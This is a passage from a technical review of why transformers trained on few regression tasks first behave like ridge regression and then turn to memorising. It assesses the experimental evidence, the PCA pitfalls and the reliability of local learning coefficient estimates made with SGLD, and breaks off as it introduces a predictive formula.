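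With six or eight tasks, the loss on new tasks dips slightly before it rises. With 16 to 128 tasks, it shows the full pattern, falling towards the loss of ridge and then climbing to that of the memorizing predictor. In the PCA plane, the curves bend towards ridge before reaching the memorizing predictor, and the bend deepens as M grows. "Transient ridge" therefore describes the upper part of this range better than the lower part, where the network moves only part of the way towards ridge.

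The runs with 182 and 256 tasks start to leave ridge but end between the two predictors. Their training loss was still falling very slowly at step 150,000, so they may not have finished moving. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks approach ridge and are still close to it when training ends.

The transient range starts at about the same number of tasks as in Panwar and colleagues' experiments but ends at a much smaller number. Their eight-layer network still departed from ridge at 2,048 tasks. Depth may be part of the reason, but the experiments also differ in width, noise, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

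These results match the three regimes that the loss-complexity tradeoff predicts, including the gradual change from one to the next. The match supports the theory only modestly, because Panwar and colleagues had already published the main pattern and Carroll and colleagues chose the theory to explain it. The behaviour is also consistent with any other account in which ridge is easier to learn and the memorizing predictor is more accurate.

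### Which positions drive the effect

Carroll and colleagues measured how strongly the predictions at each position contribute to the second axis. Positions 3, 4 and 5, where the context contains two, three and four complete examples respectively, contribute most. Positions 1 and 2 contribute most to the third component, and later positions to the fourth.

A rough calculation shows why the effect is strongest there. Suppose there are 64 training tasks. With an empty context, both predictors have almost no information about the task, so their errors are similar. Each example rules out most of the wrong tasks, because a wrong task typically misses the label by about 4, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.35. After three examples, the memorizing predictor has usually identified the right task. Those examples give ridge information about only three of the task's eight dimensions,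 so its expected squared error is still about 5. With more examples, ridge's error falls towards that of the memorizing predictor.

Measuring only the final prediction in each sequence could therefore miss most of the effect. Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the network on all 16 positions and consider this choice important for their results.

### Turning curves can arise by chance

A curve that approaches ridge and then turns away looks like strong evidence, but PCA can produce turning curves from data with no such structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. They proved that, for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along the k-th component after t of n steps is proportional to

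$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The first component therefore moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second falls and then rises again. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. In this plot, the walk appears to approach a point, turn halfway through and move away, even though it is not directed towards any point. The first two components explain about 80% of the variance, so a high percentage of explained variance would not rule out this kind of artefact.

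The problem extends beyond random walks. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss similar results from neuroscience, where PCA turns signals that merely change smoothly into oscillating components. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components and that plots of one component against another often have shapes that seem meaningful. A network's outputs also change fairly smoothly during training.

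Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they trust the turning points only because the loss on new tasks supports them. That loss is computed without PCA, on different sequences with different tasks. Its minimum in each run coincides with the turning point along the second axis. It's hard to see why an artefact would match it run by run, or why the bend would be absent with few tasks and deepen as M grows. The loss on new tasks is thus the main evidence that the networks approach ridge and leave it. PCA also shows that the detour affects predictions on a training task, where behaving like ridge makes the network less accurate.

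### Critical times and the rising learning rate

Carroll and colleagues call the step at which a run's loss on new tasks is lowest its critical time. Getting better at regression in general lowers this loss, while specializing in the training tasks raises it, and the minimum comes when these two effects balance. Specialization may have begun well before then, so the critical time does not mark the start of memorization.

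The table gives five of the critical times, along with two figures calculated from the learning-rate schedule.

| Training tasks (M) | Critical time (steps) | Learning rate at that step, as a share of its maximum | Equivalent number of steps at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | 66 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 6% | 101 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | 846 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | 2,161 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | 8,821 |

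The critical time rises with M throughout the transient range, as the tradeoff predicts, but the increase is uneven. It rises only from 3,030 to 3,300 steps between 24 and 46 tasks, then almost triples by 64 tasks. The position of a minimum can jump when a curve has a flat bottom or two dips of similar depth, so the jump does not necessarily reflect a sudden change in how the network learns. The jump may also be specific to these runs, which used only one seed.

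All the critical times in the table fall within the first 50,000 steps, the warm-up, when the learning rate was still increasing. Steps early in the warm-up change the parameters much less than later ones, so the number of steps is an uneven measure of training progress. The last column corrects for this by adding up the learning rates of all the steps so far. During the warm-up, the total after $t$ steps is equivalent to $t^2/100{,}000$ steps at the maximum rate. The correction is approximate, but it suits Adam, the optimizer Carroll and colleagues used, because Adam rescales gradients so that the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate.

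How fast the critical time grows with the number of tasks, M, depends heavily on how training time is measured. Between 16 and 256 tasks, the critical time grows about 12-fold in steps and about 134-fold in accumulated learning rate. It also grows about 12-fold in training sequences, because their number is proportional to the number of steps. The order of the critical times is the same on all three measures, because each measure only increases during training. But any formula fitted to the critical times would depend heavily on the measure used. Over this range, the critical time grows on average as M to the power 0.88 in steps and as twice that power in accumulated learning rate, so a direct comparison with the power of 0.47 from Raventós and colleagues' runs would mean little.

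The warm-up is unlikely to cause the detour. All 24 runs had the same schedule, so the warm-up can't explain why some left ridge and others stayed. The detour that Panwar and colleagues found also persisted without a learning-rate schedule, although its size and shape changed. The warm-up could still affect where the upper boundary lies, because a network about to leave ridge late in the warm-up takes much larger steps than one about to leave early.

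Above the transient range, an early critical time does not always mean that a network has moved away from ridge. With 362 to 724 tasks, the critical time falls between steps 28,300 and 39,900, although these networks still behave like ridge at the end of training. With 1,024 tasks, it rises to step 145,300. When a network stays near ridge, its loss on new tasks barely changes for most of training, so small fluctuations can determine when the loss reaches its minimum. An early critical time is evidence of a departure only if the loss rises clearly afterwards.

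### Smaller networks

Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller transformers, all with two layers:

- one attention head per layer and a width of 128
- four heads and a width of 128
- four heads and a width of 256

All three networks showed transient ridge, and their curves over training were very similar to those of the main network. Within the transient range, the critical time rose with M in each network, though at a rate that varied across the range. The task diversity threshold was slightly higher in larger networks, which fits the difference Raventós and colleagues found between networks with four and eight layers.

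This makes it unlikely that the effect depends on a particular width or number of heads. It is weaker evidence about depth, because all four networks had the same depth. The eight-layer experiments by Panwar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their results on model size are also consistent with these findings, since larger networks are more likely to leave ridge for a given number of tasks.

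### Similar outputs do not show the same algorithm

Near its critical time, a network in the upper part of the transient range makes predictions close to those of the ridge formula. This does not show that the network computes that formula, or an equivalent one, on other kinds of input.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested this in transformers that received a new task with every sequence. The tasks had 20 dimensions, but the training inputs came only from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The networks could do the regression on new inputs from that subspace but failed on inputs from the whole space, where least squares works once it has enough examples. Even on inputs like those in training, their error with long contexts was orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. Restricting the tasks instead of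 the inputs gave very similar results, but that version is less informative because the best Bayesian predictor for tasks from a subspace would also fail on tasks outside it.

A change of scale alone can make a trained transformer fail. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that the squared error of a trained 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 100 million when its inputs were made ten times larger. Ridge's estimate is proportional to the labels, so multiplying all the labels and the true task by ten would raise its squared error only by a factor of 100.

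Carroll and colleagues trained their networks on inputs from all eight dimensions, so the subspace result does not apply to them directly. They also tested the networks on new tasks, but these came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, with the same kind of inputs and noise. They accept that their networks may not follow either ideal predictor on all sequences. "Ridge" and "memorizing" therefore describe behaviour on typical sequences.

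That is enough for the loss side of the tradeoff, because the training loss depends only on sequences from the training distribution. But the LLC, which measures complexity, also depends on how the parameters produce those predictions, so Carroll and colleagues had to estimate it from the trained networks.

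## The measured complexity of fully trained transformers

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC because nobody can directly measure the volume that defines it in a network with 2.65 million parameters. They used an estimator from Lau and colleagues, which randomly shifts the trained parameters and records how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one, the loss rises only a little and the estimate is low.

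### The estimator

Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters and $\ell_n$ the average loss on $n$ samples. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many parameter settings $w$ near $w^*$, with probability density proportional to $\exp\!\big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$.
2. Average the loss over the draws and subtract the loss at $w^*$.
3. Multiply this average rise by $n\beta$.

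$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ multiplies $n$ in the posterior, so $n\beta$ acts as an effective sample size. The localization strength $\gamma$ keeps the draws near $w^*$.

A short calculation shows why this gives the LLC. If the volume of settings whose loss is within $r$ of the minimum is proportional to $r^{\lambda}$, and we ignore the localization term, the density of draws with a rise of exactly $r$ is proportional to $r^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta r}$. The factor $r^{\lambda-1}$ reflects how many settings have that rise, and the exponential is the weight of each. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average rise by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$, the LLC. For the loss $w^2$, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$, the estimate is 1/4.

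Lau and colleagues derived the same estimator from the free energy formula. Solving that formula for the LLC gives the free energy minus $n\ell_n(w^*)$, all divided by $\log n$, but the free energy of a large network is an intractable integral. They replaced it with the average of $n\ell_n(w)$ over draws at $\beta = 1/\log n$, which Watanabe had shown to match the free energy in its leading terms. They also replaced the small ball around $w^*$ with the Gaussian localization term. Their experiments support the conjecture that this last change leaves the LLC the same, but it has not been proved.

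Any effective sample size gives the right answer in the gamma calculation, but in a real network the volume law holds only for small rises in loss. A low effective sample size lets the draws reach settings where the loss has risen too far for the law to apply. With a million samples, the theoretical choice of $\beta$ gives an effective sample size of about 72,000, whereas Carroll and colleagues used 30.

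### Sampling with SGLD

To produce the draws, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\gamma\,(w^*-w) - n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w)\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a small random batch and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient term pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the localization term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise pushes them in random directions. A sequence of such steps is called a chain. The early steps still reflect the starting point, so researchers discard them as a "burn-in".

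Carroll and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size ($n\beta$) | 30 | Higher values keep the draws at lower loss |
| Localization strength ($\gamma$) | 0.01 | Higher values keep the draws closer to $w^*$ |
| Step size ($\epsilon$) | 0.00005 | Too small and the chain explores too little; too large and it becomes unstable |
| Chains | 8 | Independent repeats, averaged |
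| Steps per chain | 4,000 | The first 2,500 are burn-in, leaving 1,500 |
| Batch size | 1,024 sequences | Larger batches give less noisy gradients |

They chose the step size and the effective sample size by trying a grid of values on a few runs and checkpoints. They looked for a range in which the estimate hardly changed with the step size, and made the effective sample size as large as they could within that limit. They then used the same settings for every network.

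With these values the localization term has almost no influence. In a direction where the loss is flat, 4,000 steps of noise spread a parameter by about 0.45. The localization term would allow a spread of about 10, but the chain would need millions of steps to reach it. The length of the chain therefore determines how far the sampler moves in such directions.

### Loss and complexity at the end of training

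Carroll and colleagues used the formulas for the ridge and memorizing predictors to calculate their loss on each training distribution. The gap between the two losses shrinks as the number of tasks, M, grows, but this is not much of a test because it follows from the mathematics of the predictors. The trained transformers reach about the same loss as the predictor they resemble, whether M is small or large.

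The LLC trend could have turned out differently. The formulas have no LLC, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it for each network at the end of training. They used networks trained on few tasks to represent the memorizing solution and the M = ∞ network to represent ridge.

The LLC of the memorizing networks rises with M. It starts below the ridge value and crosses it as the detour through ridge first appears. Above 32 tasks, the LLC unexpectedly levels off. Networks trained on many tasks have LLCs close to that of the M = ∞ network. The three smaller transformers show broadly the same pattern.

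### How far this confirms the tradeoff

The crossing is the study's best evidence for the role of complexity. The estimator uses no information about performance on new tasks or the path of training, so the crossing could have come at a quite different M or not at all. For the same reason, "simpler" here does not just mean "learned first". Still, the agreement is only about which LLC is higher and roughly where the order changes, in networks trained from a single seed.

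At high M, the theory predicts that the memorizing solution is much more complex than ridge. Carroll and colleagues could not check this, because none of their runs with many tasks ended at the memorizing solution. The prediction extrapolates from the low-M trend, which had already flattened by 32 tasks.

The comparison with ridge also assumes that ridge's LLC is the same across task distributions. The LLC depends on the data as well as the parameters, and Carroll and colleagues measured ridge's LLC on unlimited tasks, then compared it with the LLCs of memorizing networks trained on, say, 64 tasks. On 64 tasks, ridge may not even be a minimum of the loss, and its LLC there may be different or undefined. Networks trained on thousands of tasks have similar LLCs, which gives some support to a single ridge value, but their training distributions are already close to the unlimited one.

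#### The plateau above 32 tasks

If a network has to store every task, its LLC should keep rising as M, the number of tasks, increases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor. A network that stores 128 tasks imprecisely could be no more complex than one that stores 32 tasks well.

The low effective sample size may also contribute. Suppose a network forgets one of its M tasks and predicts as ridge would on sequences from that task. If the estimator uses the squared error from training, the overall loss rises by about 0.05 with 32 tasks but only about 0.01 with 128, because each task makes up a smaller share of the data. At an effective sample size of 30, a rise of 0.05 cuts a parameter setting's weight to about 22%, while a rise of 0.01 cuts it only to 74%. The sampler therefore hardly penalizes forgetting a task when there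 are many, and the LLC estimate could level off even if the true LLC kept rising. This fits Chen and Murfet's finding that LLC estimates can be insensitive to fine detail in the data. Repeating the estimates at higher effective sample sizes would test this explanation.

#### Critical times on the plateau

The plateau also makes the critical times harder to explain. If the LLC gap is the same from 32 to 128 tasks and the lower-order terms in the log-odds formula cancel, only the shrinking loss gap can delay the switch.

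The loss gap does not shrink enough as the number of tasks grows from 32 to 128. Either way, the memorizing predictor has usually identified the task after three examples, so later positions contribute almost the same amount to the gap. By a rough calculation, the average gap is at most about 2.1 for 32 tasks and at least about 1.1 for 128, so it shrinks by less than a factor of two.

If the LLC gap were constant, the formula would then predict a crossover at most twice as late. The critical time rises by a factor of 4.6 in steps, and by more after correcting for the rising learning rate. The comparison is only approximate, because the critical time does not mark the exact moment of the switch. But it suggests that the true LLC gap grows where the estimates are flat, that the lower-order terms matter, or that gradient training does not follow the formula's timing.

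### Whether the chains had settled

An SGLD estimate is reliable only if the chain has stopped drifting. When a chain starts at a minimum, its loss normally climbs at first and then levels off. The chain takes longest to explore directions in which the loss rises gently. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise in the chain's loss can mean the estimate is much too low.

Carroll and colleagues checked 25 checkpoints by comparing the mean of the first tenth of each post-burn-in trace with the mean of its last half. The two differed by less than 1% of the overall mean for 16 checkpoints and by less than 2% for 22. If these percentages refer to the loss, the percentage error in the LLC is larger, because the LLC depends only on how much the loss rises during sampling. For example, if the loss rises from 2.7 to 3.7, a 1% drift in the loss is almost 4% of the rise.

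The Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the same two means relative to the sampling noise, gave a worse result. Values between −2 and 2 normally indicate a suitable burn-in, and most chains fell well outside that range. Carroll and colleagues disregarded the result because the test is sensitive to tiny trends when the samples are tightly clustered. Their reasoning is sound for judging the size of the drift within 1,500 steps, but it does not show how much further the chains would have drifted if run longer.

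The sampling chains had settled least at the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, and these networks determine where the LLC crosses the ridge value. If the losses were still climbing when the chains ended, the true LLCs are higher than the estimates, and the crossing occurs at a smaller M. Longer chains for these networks would show how much the crossing moves.

### Tests against known values

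Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks are singular for the same reason as the two-parameter network that outputs $abx$. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among such a network's best parameters.

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula in 545 randomly generated networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the formula closely across this range. However, the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best parameters, so the LLC at the parameters they tested could have been higher.

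Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers, again in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD, which Carroll and colleagues used, was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, where the true LLC is lowest. Larger steps did not fix this and made more chains fail. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter, worked over a wider range of step sizes. It was also better at ranking solutions by LLC, though it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions.

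If the same error occurs in transformers, it would probably exaggerate real differences in complexity more often than reverse them. The comparison with ridge depends on ranking the complexities correctly, so repeating the comparison with the adaptive sampler would be a useful check.

These tests do not show that the transformer estimates are accurate. Both deep linear network studies used the theoretical inverse temperature, which gave an effective sample size in the thousands or tens of thousands. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy that other models can have. Existing proofs that SGLD converges also assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly far from the minimum, which is false even for a two-layer deep linear network.

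Exact learning coefficients are also available for very small models, though transformers are far too large for such exact methods. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes them for any model with two parameters. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, with artificial noise added, to isolate the sources of error in an estimator.

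### Tests in transformers

Without known LLC values to compare against, researchers can only check whether estimates in transformers are stable and agree with other measures. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model over the course of training. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Carroll and colleagues searched for a range of stable step sizes, which gives some protection against such errors, but they searched on only a few checkpoints.

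The sampler's other settings can matter even more. Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained model, changing only these settings, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that comparisons between networks need identical settings, which Carroll and colleagues used. The errors can still differ between networks, though, because the sampler's accuracy also depends on the solution.

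Compressibility provides a more independent check. A network with a low LLC has many nearby parameter settings that also work well, so it should tolerate cruder rounding of its parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of distinct parameter values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded some checkpoints.

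The agreement is encouraging but less conclusive than the R² makes it look. For most of the models, both quantities rise steadily during training, and any two quantities that do this will be strongly correlated. The derivation by Urdshals and colleagues also predicts that the LLC is proportional to the number of bits per parameter, which is the logarithm of the number of values each parameter can take, but the straight lines fit the number of values itself. The relation was looser when they compressed the models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones instead. In the largest model, compressibility stopped changing late in training while the LLC kept rising.

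Urdshals and colleagues also used an effective sample size of 30, because the theoretical choice was unstable for these models. Their LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic for models with millions to billions of parameters.

The same setting limits the estimates for the regression transformers. On new tasks, ridge has an average squared error of about 2.7, including noise, compared with about 8.1 for a network that always predicts zero. An LLC estimate above about 160 for the ridge network would therefore mean the sampled networks did worse, on average, than predicting zero. Estimates at this setting can rank solutions, but they cannot test the formula's numerical predictions, such as the LLC gap of at least 290,000 needed for a crossover at the critical time for 64 tasks.

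## The measured complexity of transformers during training

The tradeoff between loss and complexity also implies that if a network moves from a simple ridge solution to a more complex memorizing one within a single run, its LLC should rise at about the critical time, when its loss on new tasks is lowest. To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run.

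In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already used this method on a regression transformer that received a new task with every sequence. The network had no fixed set of tasks to memorize, so its LLC curve shows how complexity changes when training never favors moving away from the ridge solution.

### Stages of training with unlimited tasks

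The network has two layers with four attention heads each and a width of 64. It has 51,717 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Carroll and colleagues' main network. Its tasks have 4 dimensions, and each sequence contains 8 examples. Hoogland and colleagues trained it without weight decay for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first half of training and fell over the second half.

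They estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into stages. The idea comes from Bayesian inference, where the posterior can stay around one solution for a while before it shifts to another. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. This produced five stages, of which the first four involve clear changes:

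| Steps | LLC | What changes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Rises | It learns to predict zero, whatever the context |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | It learns to use the examples in the context |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | Falls | Many weights in its final normalization layer shrink to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | Falls | The shrinking spreads to earlier normalization layers |

Zero is also what ridge predicts from an empty context, whereas the memorizing predictor uses the average of the M training tasks. In separate runs with finite M, Hoogland and colleagues found that the networks came closer to this average than to zero. So even before a network can do regression, it has picked up a little information about its particular tasks. (These runs used a higher learning rate and accidentally left out one matrix from the attention layers.)

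At the start of the second stage, the network gets better at early positions in the sequence and temporarily worse at later ones. The benefit it gets from examples after the fourth stops growing at about step 23,000, while the benefit from the first few examples grows until the end of training. Ridge and the memorizing predictor also differ most at early positions, so the network is still refining the predictions that matter most for transient ridge long after it has learned to use the context.

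In the third and fourth stages, accuracy continues to improve slightly on typical sequences but gets worse on sequences whose inputs have more than about three times the usual variance. In the original measurements, the network kept improving on large tasks and got worse only on large inputs, although Carroll and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of accuracy on unusually large tasks.

Hoogland and colleagues found the same five stages, with little variation, in all five random seeds they tried. The exact boundaries depend on how much they smoothed the curve and how close to zero they required the slope to be, but the overall rise and fall do not. Measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise at about step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling.

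### How collapsing weights can lower the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues call the shrinking of weights in the later stages "collapse" and think it explains part of the fall in the LLC. A normalization layer rescales the network's internal values, multiplies each one by a learned weight, and adds a learned bias. If the weight and bias for one dimension are both zero, the layer always outputs zero for that dimension. The parameters in the next layer that multiply this zero can then take any value without affecting the network's output.

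Each parameter that becomes completely free in this way lowers the LLC by 1/2. In a layer with 64 outputs, 64 parameters multiply each input, so shutting off one input could lower the LLC by up to 32.

Other parts of the network also simplify. The four input coordinates and the label could occupy five directions in the network's internal representation. Late in the second stage, the variance along one of these directions begins to fall, eventually reaching only 2.9% of the total, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The network then stores inputs and labels in the same four-dimensional space. Some attention heads come to attend to a fixed position, such as the one just before, whatever the sequence contains.

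These arguments strictly apply only when a weight is exactly zero. In practice the weights become small, and they shrink less in the middle layers than in the final one. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat collapse as a likely contributor to the fall in the LLC and leave open whether it explains all of it. They also do not claim that a preference for low LLC causes the collapse.

Like grokking, the fall in the LLC is hard to explain with a theory based on the tradeoff, because the network becomes simpler while its loss stays the same or improves slightly. The fall's late timing suggests that a network's LLC also depends on how long gradient descent takes to find simpler parameters.

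The learning rate may also contribute, since it was still rising when the LLC began to fall. But the LLC can fall at a constant learning rate, as it did between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues also trained.

### What an estimate means in mid-training

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one, because nearby parameters still have lower loss. SGLD, the noisy gradient descent used to estimate the LLC, can reach those parameters. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss around the checkpoint, so it is too low if the sampler moves to parameters with lower loss, and it can even be negative.

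A rough calculation shows how large this error could be. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, each sampling step moves the parameters downhill by 0.00075 times the gradient. If the gradient stayed constant, the parameters' average displacement from their starting point, over the steps that count towards the estimate, would be about 2.4 times the gradient. The estimate would then be too low by about 73 times the squared length of the gradient, which is less than 1 for a gradient of length 0.1 but about 73 for a gradient of length 1. An error of 73 is large, because an estimate of about 160 for ridge already means that the sampled networks do no better than predicting zero.

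Hoogland and colleagues limited this drift with a strong localization term, which pulls the sampler back towards the checkpoint. Carroll and colleagues also mention localization as a reason mid-training estimates are stable, but their term was thousands of times weaker. In their experiments, the short chains were mainly what kept the sampler near the checkpoint.

Estimates can also be too high. Hoogland and colleagues found that sampler settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, when the loss landscape is more complicated, and make the estimates diverge.

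No theory yet explains what a stable estimate measures at such a checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may be the LLC for a different loss function that has a critical point at the current parameters. The coarser version of the data that Chen and Murfet describe could define such a function, but nobody has shown this for regression. The safest reading is that the estimate measures how sensitive the loss is to random shifts of the parameters around the checkpoint.

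Two studies of other transformers tested whether such estimates track known changes in structure. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in a two-layer language model. The curves fell into groups that matched the heads' functions, and showed that two heads with the same function had formed several thousand steps apart. Disabling each of the two in turn confirmed which had formed first. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The LLC was high while the heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers and fell as they divided the numbers between them. Without weight decay, this fall came between steps 1,985 and 10,066.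 In a version with three heads, however, one head began to suppress the output of the other two at about step 5,859 without a corresponding change in the LLC. In a version with one head, the LLC fell slightly even though there was no other head to share the work.

A clear change in the LLC is thus reasonable evidence that something in the network has changed, but a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing has. Wang and colleagues, and Urdshals and Urdshals, trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that researchers have so far matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and have not used them to predict a transition.

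### LLC curves at each number of tasks

Unless M, the number of training tasks, is very small, the LLC curves in Carroll and colleagues' runs broadly resemble the curve for unlimited tasks. They plateau early, probably while the network's predictions ignore the context. In every run, the LLC falls later in training. With many tasks, the curve follows the unlimited-task curve to the end.

Among networks that approach ridge and then leave it, the LLC spikes at about the critical time for some of the smaller M. The tradeoff predicts this when a network moves from a simple solution to a complex one. The match in timing is meaningful because the critical time comes from the loss on new tasks, while the LLC comes from the loss on training tasks.

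For larger M in the range, the LLC spike is weak or missing, so no distinct rise marks the move from ridge to memorizing. The LLC still stays above the unlimited-task curve and ends higher, which fits the idea that memorizing is more complex than ridge. But according to the theory, the rise should instead grow with M, because a network that memorizes more tasks should gain more complexity when it leaves ridge. The LLC evidence is therefore weakest where the networks come closest to ridge and the detour is easiest to see in their behaviour.

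Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fall in the LLC, shared by all the runs, hides the missing spikes. The critical time comes later as M rises, and near the task diversity threshold it roughly overlaps with this fall. A fall caused by collapsing weights could cancel out a rise caused by memorization. Collapse might also make it harder for a network to move away from the ridge solution, which is one possible reason ridge persists when there are many tasks.

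This explanation is plausible but untested. Carroll and colleagues infer the collapse from the similarity between their curves and those of Hoogland and colleagues, whose network was much smaller. Examining the normalization weights in Carroll and colleagues' saved checkpoints would show whether and when the collapse happened in their networks.

The estimator could also fail to show a rise, because the low effective sample size may make it greatly underestimate the complexity of memorizing many tasks. Drift towards lower loss would reduce the estimate further while a network is moving away from ridge. These errors could explain a missing spike, but they would not produce the spikes at smaller M.

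Alternatively, the spikes may occur because a network that is changing methods keeps parts of the old one while it builds the new one. Its complexity would then be temporarily high even if the two methods were equally complex. Similarly, the list-sorting network's LLC was highest while its heads did overlapping work. At the smallest M in the transient range, the memorizing network's final LLC is close to that of ridge, so a lasting difference between the two solutions would explain only a small rise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much of each spike remains after they allow for the general fall.

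### Which solutions govern development

The LLC comparison at the end of training relies on the assumption, made in Carroll and colleagues' main explanation, that the final parameters govern development from the start. In an appendix, they consider an alternative in which earlier versions of the ridge and memorizing solutions govern the detour and the network simplifies afterwards.

If the final solutions determine how a transformer develops, the detour through ridge should first appear at about the number of tasks where the memorizing network's final LLC overtakes that of ridge, and it did. The simplest version of this explanation also predicts that a network near ridge in mid-training has about the same LLC as the final ridge network, and that after leaving ridge it moves to the memorizing network's final LLC and stays there.

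The curves fit this second prediction less well. With unlimited tasks, the LLC falls substantially while the network's behaviour on typical sequences hardly changes, so ridge does not have a single complexity throughout training. The memorizing networks also undergo this fall, so their final LLCs may differ from those they had when they left ridge.

If intermediate solutions govern the detour, the LLC should rise when an early memorizing solution replaces an early form of ridge, and fall later as the network simplifies. The spikes at smaller M match this prediction. But the LLC should also rise at larger M, where a rise is hard to see, so this explanation holds only if the general fall in the LLC or error in the estimates obscures it.

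The intermediate reading is also harder to test. A network passes through the intermediate solutions without settling at them, so researchers have no direct way to find these solutions' parameters and measure their loss and LLC. The final LLCs would be only indirect evidence, because their order could change as they fall. Suppose the early ridge solution has an LLC of 100 and the early memorizing solution has an LLC of 120. If both LLCs later fall by 40, the memorizing solution is still more complex at the end. If the ridge solution's LLC falls by 20 and the memorizing solution's falls by 45, the ridge solution ends up more complex, even though it was simpler when training was selecting between them.

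Carroll and colleagues propose preventing the collapse and then measuring the LLC again. One way to prevent it would be to hold the normalization weights fixed during training. If the spikes then appeared across the whole transient range and grew with M, that would support the idea that the network moves to a more complex solution when it leaves ridge. If they were still missing at larger M, collapse could not be the reason, and the next step would be to repeat the estimates at a higher effective sample size.

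## Predicting transformer outputs from loss and complexity

LLC estimates can rank solutions by complexity, but they are too uncertain to predict when a transformer will leave the ridge solution. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs from the loss and complexity of the ideal predictors, without using the network's weights. They fitted the formula's three free parameters to trained networks.

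The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under limited resources. Here the learner is a transformer in training, and its assumed limits are inefficient use of data and a bias towards simple solutions.

### The formula

The model treats the transformer's output as a weighted average of two predictors. One is the memorizing predictor. The other, the generalizing predictor, takes as its prior the distribution from which the tasks originally came, so in linear regression it is ridge. With weight $p$ on the memorizing predictor, the output is

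$$f = p\,f_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,f_{\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of memorizing. After $N$ training steps on M tasks, it is

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta\ell(M) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

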